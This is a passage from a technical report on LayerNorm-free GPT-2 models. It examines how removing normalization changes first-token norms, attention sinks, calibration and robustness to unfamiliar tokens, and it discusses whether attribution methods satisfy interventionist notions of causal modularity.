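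## Judging what an LN-free model can be used for

An analyst can calculate exactly what a component of an LN-free GPT-2 contributes directly to a logit. But fine-tuning has changed the weights, so the result describes a new model. Most people who use an LN-free model want to learn about the original, or about transformers with normalization in general, so they need to know which parts of the new model still work as they did before.

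### The first token

The clearest internal change is at the first position of a text. Baroni and colleagues measured the length of the residual stream vectors on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. In GPT-2 Medium and its ordinarily fine-tuned copy, the length of the first token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600 at attention layer 3, then shrinks again in the last layers. In the LN-free version, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. Since the fine-tuned copy keeps the jump, removing LN must be what eliminates it, rather than the extra training. The auxiliary loss, which penalizes unequal scales, also discourages the jump, but the jump disappeared even in runs without that loss.

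This difference affects ablations. If an experimenter removed the output that causes the jump in the original model, the stream at the first position would fall back to about 500. Layer normalization would then divide by a smaller number, so whatever remained there would enter the next layer about seven times larger. The LN-free model has neither the jump nor a divisor that could shrink, so it can't be used to study the effect of a rescaling this large.

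Many heads direct much of their attention to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Baroni and colleagues counted the heads that give it at least 30 percent of their attention. In GPT-2 Medium, the share fell from 55.3 percent (about 212 of 384 heads) in the original to 45.3 percent (about 174) in the LN-free version. This drop is modest given that the first token's vector is now roughly a ninth as long. A likely reason is that normalization in the original divides out the vector's length before the heads compute queries and keys. Only its direction could distinguish the first token, and that direction can stay distinctive when the vector is shorter. The comparison leaves out the fine-tuned copy, so some of the drop may come from training on OpenWebText.

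### Confidence and calibration

The LN-free GPT-2 Medium is also more confident and less well calibrated than the original. Its average output entropy is 2.53, down from 2.86, which is like choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens instead of 17.5. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so a model that is 60 percent confident but right only 57 percent of the time has an error of 0.03. The LN-free model's error is 0.034. The July 2025 preprint gives the original's error as 0.0019, with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The intended value is almost certainly 0.019, so the error slightly less than doubled.

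The GPT-2 XL results include the fine-tuned copy and suggest a different cause for much of the overconfidence. The third row of the table is calculated from the first two.

| GPT-2 XL, filtered Pile | Original | Fine-tuned with LN | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

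If a model's probabilities match how often each token really occurs, its average loss equals its average entropy. A loss above the entropy suggests overconfidence. In XL, this gap grows by 0.041, of which ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 0.036 and removing LayerNorm only 0.005. Calibration error rises only in the LN-free model, but by just 0.003. Baroni and colleagues describe all their LN-free models as significantly overconfident compared with their counterparts, which is too strong for XL.

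They suspected that the loss of the confidence neurons was partly responsible, and tested this in GPT-2 small. Ablating the top three in the fine-tuned copy brought its entropy to about 2.785, matching the LN-free model. But the losses still differed by about 0.06, nearly the whole gap between the two models on this text. Disabling these neurons could therefore explain the lower entropy in GPT-2 small, but not the worse predictions.

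Another possible cause of the overconfidence is the logit growth that Kanavalau and colleagues observed without a final normalization, which the older auxiliary loss would not reliably prevent. Their fixed-target loss strongly suppressed this growth in small models, but they did not measure calibration. The conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause as an open question.

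### Why GPT-2 XL fails on unfamiliar characters

The LN-free GPT-2 XL has a mean loss of 130 on the unfiltered Pile, but its median loss is close to the original's. Three sequences cause the high mean, and to raise it that far, their loss must average more than 400,000 per token. One contains a court opinion, another Go code, and the third a software licence followed by C++ code.

All three contain tokens missing from the fine-tuning text. Baroni and colleagues compared a million samples from each dataset and found that tabs, carriage returns, form feeds and non-breaking spaces occurred as tokens in the Pile but not in OpenWebText. Tabs alone appeared 4.3 million times in the Pile samples.

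The high losses extend beyond the unfamiliar tokens. In the Go code, the first tab has a loss of 51, and the next few tokens have losses of about 9 to 15. After "func init", the loss rises to about 600,000 and then remains in the thousands or higher. Even the common word "in" has a loss of more than 10,000.

Such losses are impossible with an ordinary final normalization. Leaving its bias aside, the normalized stream has length $\sqrt d$, so for a correct token $y$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens,

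$$\text{loss}\le \ln V+\sqrt d\,\max_t|u_t-u_y|$$

where $u_t$ is the unembedding row for token $t$. For GPT-2 XL, $\ln V$ is about 10.8 and $\sqrt d$ is 40. If no two rows were more than 10 apart, the loss could never exceed about 411. With a constant divisor $\bar S$, the factor $\sqrt d$ becomes $|r|/\bar S$, which has no upper limit.

Baroni and colleagues list the losses on these texts but not the stream lengths, so how the streams grew can only be inferred. The likely mechanism is the one they suspect in the failed fine-tuning runs, where an excess in one layer carries into the next. With LayerNorm, a stream that starts at length 100 and gains 20 in the same direction from each of 48 blocks ends at 1,060. With a constant divisor, a block's output can grow roughly in proportion to its input, because GELU is almost linear for large positive inputs and the value path of an attention head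 is linear. If each block adds 20 percent of the current length, the stream ends at about 630,000. Fine-tuning presumably prevents this growth on text like OpenWebText, but it never had to prevent it after a tab.

Attention could then spread the damage to later positions. Once the stream at one position is far too long, positions that attend to it receive a value vector that is also far too long. Even with an attention weight of 0.01, that vector can outweigh everything else the head moves.

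The models that Kanavalau and colleagues made by gradually removing normalization did not collapse in this way, but the larger ones still handled unusual text less well than the models with LayerNorm. The table shows how much higher each model's loss was on the full Pile than on the filtered version.

| Model | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with LN | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| LN-free, layers removed in sequence | 0.23 | 127.8 |
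| Faded, final LN kept | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Faded, LN-free | 0.17 | 0.25 |

These are single runs, and the two smaller sizes show no consistent pattern. Still, the result for the Large model with its final LayerNorm intact is informative, because that layer limits how large the logits can become but can't correct a residual stream that already points in the wrong direction. Kanavalau and colleagues leave robustness to outliers and unfamiliar text as an open question.

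### How the claim about LayerNorm became narrower

The small increase in average loss led to some broad claims. In 2024, Heimersheim wrote that LayerNorm layers "do not play a crucial role in transformer models" at inference. Besides the loss, the evidence included HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages. The LN-free GPT-2 small was only half a percentage point less accurate on it. In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues went further and claimed that LayerNorm plays no substantial role in language modeling.

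Baroni and colleagues narrowed this claim twice. For a NeurIPS workshop that September, they changed what the experiment was supposed to show, calling LayerNorm only "not essential at inference to maintain comparable performance in language modeling". The ICLR 2026 version then limited the claim to the GPT-2 models and added "Small" to the title.

The first revision is the more important one for interpretability. Removing a part and retraining shows that other weights can do nearly the same job without it, not that the original weights made no use of it. GPT-2's original weights depended heavily on LN, since Heimersheim's first attempt to replace all the scales at once broke the model. Average loss can also hide large changes in behaviour, as the XL model's nearly normal median shows.

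The evidence therefore supports the claim that all four sizes of GPT-2 can, with suitable weights, predict ordinary web text almost as well without normalization. This was far from obvious beforehand. It is weak evidence about how the original GPT-2 computes its predictions, and weaker evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

### Whether circuits carry over

No published study appears to have traced a complete circuit in an LN-free GPT-2 and compared it head by head with the original model's circuit. The nearest evidence is attribution patching on IOI prompts by Baroni and colleagues, which gave very similar results across layers in the original, fine-tuned and LN-free versions of GPT-2 small. This suggests that information about the names passes through similar positions at similar depths in all three. But the patches replaced the whole residual stream, so the results would look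 much the same if a different head in the same layer performed the same function.

Fine-tuning alone can change self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained a model on the IOI task itself and found that the self-repair of L9H9, a Name Mover Head, increased roughly linearly with training until it shifted abruptly. The proposed explanation is that dropout and the strengthening of the circuit created more backup heads, though the paper calls for further investigation. Training on general web text is much less targeted, so its effect on this circuit is probably smaller, but it may not be zero.

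Somani's work is the most developed later use of a model without normalization, although it starts from a variant trained from scratch rather than one of the released LN-free models. In one task, the model must close a quotation with the right kind of mark, single or double. Before any further changes to the norm-free model, zero-ablating two important heads, L7H11 and L9H0, together left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct. Ablating the entire selected circuit left 710 correct, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The model therefore had another route to the answer when the two heads were ablated, even though it had no normalization divisor that could change in response. This demonstrates redundancy without normalization, but not self-repair, because the experiment counts correct answers rather than changes in logits, and the other route may have been equally active before the ablation.

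A circuit can still be large in a model without normalization. On a similar task with brackets, the search reached perfect agreement on new prompts only with a circuit of 340 connections that included all 144 heads. Somani did not run the same search on the version with LayerNorm, so the result doesn't show whether removing LayerNorm made the behaviour easier or harder to locate.

For Somani's purpose this matters less, because the proofs concern the altered model itself. One of them establishes how far every entry of the final stream can change without changing the answer. If $y$ is the model's choice and the final layer is linear, the limit is

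$$\rho=\min_{t\ne y}\frac{\ell_y-\ell_t}{\lVert u_y-u_t\rVert_1}$$

where $t$ runs over the other candidates and the denominator adds up the absolute differences between two unembedding rows. If the lead is 3 logits and the differences add up to 150, no change smaller than 0.02 per entry can reverse the order. A final LayerNorm without a bias would allow a similar test, because dividing by a positive number never changes which candidate leads. The greater benefit comes from removing the other 24 layers. Somani verified a three-connection circuit for the quotation task in this way, but only after replacing its attention head's pattern with a short program. Somani makes no claim that the unmodified model works like this.

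### Repeating the self-repair measurements

Nobody appears to have repeated Rushing and Nanda's measurements, or the search for backup heads, on an LN-free model. Comparing the LN-free model with the original alone would not be enough, since they differ in both training and normalization. Four sets of runs on GPT-2 small would separate the causes:

| Model and scales | What the difference from the row above measures |
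|---|---|
| Original, scales recomputed | (starting point) |
| Fine-tuned with LN, scales recomputed | Training on OpenWebText |
| Fine-tuned with LN, scales frozen | Rescaling |
| LN-free | Adaptation of the weights to constant divisors |

On ordinary text, the experimenter would ablate single heads and record self-repair along with the changes in every later component's DLA. The normalization term must be zero in the LN-free model, so any other value would indicate an error in the code. The experiment would test whether the later components' share of the repair is the same as in the frozen runs. If it is larger, the model may have learned to compensate in another way while adapting to the constant divisors.

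On the IOI task, the experimenter would first identify the Name Movers again in each model, then remove them and measure how much each other head's effect grows. *Conditional Co-Ablation* gives a reason to expect the backups to survive, because in the original GPT-2 small they kept 81 percent of their growth when the scales were frozen. As a control, the paper also removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage at similar depths. Ranking heads by their growth after these removals identified the known backups with an AUC of about 0.4, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for the Name Movers. The same control in the LN-free model would show whether any growth is a specific response to losing the Name Movers.

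If the backups disappeared in the LN-free model but not in the frozen runs, the cause would probably be that the weights adapted, not that rescaling was lost. One fine-tuning run could also produce this result by chance, so the experiment needs several. Baroni and colleagues needed about 2.5 GPU hours for one LN-free GPT-2 small and its fine-tuned control, so ten pairs would take only about 25 GPU hours.

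### Checks for anyone using an LN-free model

1. **Confirm that normalization is really off.** Doubling the final stream should double the logits, apart from a constant. In TransformerLens, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* recommends setting `normalization_type` to `None` after loading the model. Otherwise `apply_ln_to_stack`, a function used in calculating DLA, gives wrong results.
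2. **Run the ordinarily fine-tuned copy too.** If it differs from the original in the same way as the LN-free model, the extra training is the likely cause.
3. **Repeat the most important ablations in the original**, once with the scales recomputed and once with them frozen. A head that matters only in the LN-free model is a finding about that model alone.
4. **Remove texts with tokens that are missing from OpenWebText**, and report the median loss as well as the mean. This excludes any code indented with tabs, so the released XL model is a poor choice for studying how GPT-2 handles code.
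5. **Use the original to study confidence, attention sinks or the first token.** Removing LayerNorm changes all of these, and a precise attribution in the LN-free model can't recover how they worked before.

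## Deciding whether the coupling breaks modularity

Interpretability researchers usually study components one at a time, which makes sense only if the components are modular in some way. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field has mostly assumed this without arguing for it. Normalization seems to contradict the assumption, because removing one component rescales the others. Whether it does depends on what "modular" means, and philosophers of causation have a precise definition.

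### The interventionist condition

In a 2003 book, the philosopher James Woodward calls a system of equations modular if an intervention can disrupt or replace any one of them without disrupting the rest. Vervoort (2011), in *The Manipulability Account of Causation applied to Physical Systems*, quotes the definition in full. Each equation stands for one causal mechanism. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, had already linked causal reasoning to the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

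The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains the condition with two systems of equations that fit the same observations. With simple numbers, the first is $Y=2X$ and $Z=X+3Y$. Substituting for $Y$ gives the second, $Y=2X$ and $Z=7X$. The two systems agree for every value of $X$. But if $X$ is 1 and someone sets $Y$ to 0, the first predicts that $Z$ will fall from 7 to 1, and the second predicts that it will stay at 7. The system that correctly predicts the result of the intervention represents the causes.

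No philosopher or interpretability researcher appears to have applied this condition to normalization layers, so the two models below and the conclusions about them are original to this report.

### Two causal models of one network

Suppose three components write to a stream with four entries, which then passes through RMSNorm and the unembedding. The unembedding row for the token of interest is $u=(5,0,0,0)$, so its logit depends only on the first entry of the normalized stream.

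| Component | Output | Contribution before division, $p$ | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 20 | 4 |
| C | (3, 0, 4, 0) | 15 | 3 |
| Sum | (8, 4, 4, 2) | 40 | 8 |

The squares of the stream's entries average 25, so the scale is 5 and the logit is 40/5, or 8.

The first model gives the scale its own equation. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three outputs,

$$r=a+b+c,\qquad S=\sqrt{\tfrac14\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2},\qquad \ell=\frac{u\cdot r}{S}$$

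Zero-ablating A sets $a$ to zero and leaves every other equation in the model unchanged, including the one for the scale. The stream becomes (7, 4, 4, 0), so the scale becomes 4.5 and the logit becomes 35/4.5, or about 7.78. This model is modular, and its prediction is right.

The second model has only the contributions and the logit:

$$\ell=0.2\,p_A+0.2\,p_B+0.2\,p_C$$

This also gives 8 in the clean run. With $p_A$ set to 0, the second model predicts a logit of 7, but the network produces 7.78. To fit that result, the remaining weights would have to be about 0.222 instead of 0.2. Intervening on A changes the equation for the logit, so the second model is not modular.

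Attribution methods use the second model, since they hold the scale constant. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a widely used trick that does not change the computed result. That is true of the clean run, but on any other run the two models can give different results.

### Whether the missing variable is to blame

One could argue from the second model that normalization makes components non-modular, because B's effect on the logit depends on which other components are present. B writes the same vector every time, but it adds 4 to the logit when A and C are both present, 4.44 if A is missing, 5.96 if C is missing and 7.07 if both are missing.

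The second model leaves out a variable, the scale $S$, and almost any equation will look unstable if it omits a cause that varies. With the scale included, $\ell=(p_A+p_B+p_C)/S$ holds under all of these ablations. This fits the way some researchers already describe transformers. Ahmad and colleagues, for instance, treat the forward pass as a structural causal model in which the prompt is the only outside input and every activation follows from it.

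But the missing variable brings a lot of information with it. The contributions alone do not determine the scale. The 2 in A's last entry adds nothing to the logit, yet it lengthens the stream. Calculating the scale requires the length of every output and the dot product of every pair:

$$S^2=\tfrac14\left(|a|^2+|b|^2+|c|^2+2\,a\cdot b+2\,a\cdot c+2\,b\cdot c\right)$$

The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, not counting pairs that involve the MLP layers or the embedding. The first model is accurate, but in it every component affects the logit partly through a mediator shared by all the components.

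The argument and the reply are about different properties. Woodward's condition is that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, and normalization meets it. Attribution needs a stronger property, that each component's effect can be stated without knowing what the others wrote to the residual stream. Normalization breaks this property, which is better called additivity.

Some philosophers would reject the first verdict as well. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two ways a system could be modular. In one, the law for any single effect could be replaced while the other laws stayed the same. In the other, each effect has its own cause that can vary it independently. Cartwright argues that many causal systems fail the second test, and gives the example of a toaster whose rack is bolted to the lever that moves it, so that nothing inside the working toaster moves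 only the rack.

The scale passes the first test because an experimenter can overwrite it with a saved value. It fails the second because, in an ordinary run, the scale can change only if the stream changes. A confidence neuron comes closest to being a separate cause of changes in the scale, since it has little direct effect on the logits, but it still acts by writing to the stream.

Vervoort goes further and argues that equations which share variables are never modular. By that standard a transformer would not be modular even without normalization, because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as inputs. The argument assumes that an equation such as $Y=2X$ still holds after someone sets $Y$ to 0, which means $X$ must have become 0 too. This may be reasonable for some physical systems, but not for an ablation, because overwriting a head's output leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

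### Interactions between components

Vaidyanathan and colleagues study the failure of additivity in general. They compare two ways of patching a component. One puts its output from a corrupted prompt into a clean run, and the other puts its clean output into a corrupted run. If the component's effect did not depend on the rest of the model, the damage in the first case would equal the recovery in the second. They call the difference the interaction effect:

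$$\mathrm{INT}=\text{damage in the clean run}-\text{recovery in the corrupted run}$$

They prove that this is zero if everything downstream of the component is affine (a linear map plus a constant) over the range the patches cover. Otherwise, its size is limited by how far the component's output moves, how far the rest of the stream moves, and how curved the downstream computation is.

Dividing by the residual stream's length is a nonlinear operation, so normalization can produce interactions by itself. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not single it out as a cause. LayerNorm appears in their proof only as one of several smooth functions, along with softmax and GELU.

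They also define interactions between components that are patched together. The three-component network has one of these, as zero-ablating A and B shows.

| Removed | Scale | Logit | Logit with the scale frozen at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| A | 4.5 | 7.78 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 6.67 | 4 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 6 | 3 |

Removing A lowers the logit by 0.22 if B is present and by 0.67 if B is already gone, so the interaction is the difference, about 0.44. We would also expect a positive interaction from a backup head, which matters more once the main head is missing, but here neither component has responded to the other's removal. With the scale frozen, removing A lowers the logit by exactly 1 in both cases and the interaction disappears.

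This is why *Causation and Manipulability* says that in a nonlinear system one must state a causal effect relative to the values of the other causes. "Removing A worsens the result by 0.22" is true only with B and C in place.

Interactions in real models can be far too large for rescaling to explain. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring the Name Mover Head L9H9 in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. Suppose the clean difference is 4 and the direct effect of corrupting the head is to remove 2.575, leaving 1.425. The measured drop of 0.294 leaves 3.706, and for rescaling alone to make up the gap, the final scale would have to fall by about 60 percent. The largest fall that Rushing and Nanda describe for a single head is around 5 percent, though in a different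 model, Pythia-160M. Most of L9H9's interaction must come from how other components respond.

Making components write in different directions would not remove the interactions that normalization causes. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (*Superposition Without Interference?*, 2026) start from a principle close to Woodward's, that changing one causal mechanism should not influence the others. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the stream as a sum of a few features, with a penalty that pushes the features towards right angles with each other, and then fine-tune Gemma 2 2B around it. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in one test, the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still solved the arithmetic problem. Stronger penalties made such interventions more isolated.

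The theorem that limits interference between features describes a model without normalization. With normalization, even exactly orthogonal features are divided by the same number, so deleting one enlarges everything else. Swapping it for another feature of the same length that is also orthogonal to the rest leaves the divisor unchanged, so swaps are a safer test of isolation than deletions.

### Freezing the scale and fine-tuning it away

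Freezing the scale is an intervention in Woodward's sense. It replaces the equation for $S$ with a recorded value and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the example, it separates the two routes by which A affects the logit. Removing A lowers the logit by 1 when the scale is frozen, and the fall in the scale normally offsets 0.78 of that drop. But freezing the scale doesn't make A's effect in an ordinary run independent of B and C, because the scale can change there.

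Fine-tuning the normalization away replaces the equation for $S$ with a constant for all texts, but it also adjusts weights throughout the model and so alters many other equations. Heimersheim's first attempt, which put average scales into GPT-2 small all at once, came closer to replacing only one type of mechanism, and it broke the model. Modularity guarantees that the other equations stay the same, but they may not produce sensible output from their new inputs.

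In the LN-free models of Baroni and colleagues, the second causal model is correct for the final layer because the weights stay fixed under any ablation. But this does not make the additive model any more accurate for the original GPT-2.

### Stability as a matter of degree

An equation that fails under some interventions can still be useful if it fails only slightly. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, treats the stability of a causal relation as a matter of degree. For example, more than forty copies of a certain DNA repeat in the Huntingtin gene lead to Huntington's disease across many environments and genetic backgrounds, while many other links between genes and traits are much easier to disrupt. Woodward notes that people prefer explanations based on more stable relations, which is reasonable because those relations carry over better to new situations.

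By this standard, the additive model is nearly right while the scale ratio $g$ stays near 1. How near it has to be depends on the component. Under zero ablation, with later outputs held fixed, the error in the predicted logit is $(g-1)(\ell-\mathrm{DLA})$. To keep the error within 10 percent of the component's DLA, the ratio must satisfy

$$|g-1|\le\frac{0.1\,\mathrm{DLA}}{\ell-\mathrm{DLA}}$$

for a positive DLA smaller than the logit. The table gives the limits for a clean logit of 12.

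| DLA | Largest acceptable departure of $g$ from 1 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.08% |

The ratios that Rushing and Nanda plotted for one last-layer head ranged from 0.96 to 1.06. Changes this large would rarely matter for a component with a DLA of 4, but would often spoil the prediction for a DLA of 1 and nearly always for 0.1. The same description of a network can therefore be stable for its strongest components but useless for its weak ones.

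Stability also depends on what the analyst wants to predict. For effects that pass only through the final layer, the additive model ranks the tokens correctly at any ratio, apart from the influence of LayerNorm's bias, because rescaling doesn't change their order.

Some relations between components stay stable over a useful range even with normalization running as usual. Ahmad and colleagues varied their core neurons' activations across three settings between each neuron's value on the original statement and its value on the opposite one. They then fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution, with no term for the normalization scale. The lines predicted the contributions at two new settings in that range with a median error of 9 percent of the component's total response. Beyond that range, the responses levelled off and the lines no longer applied.
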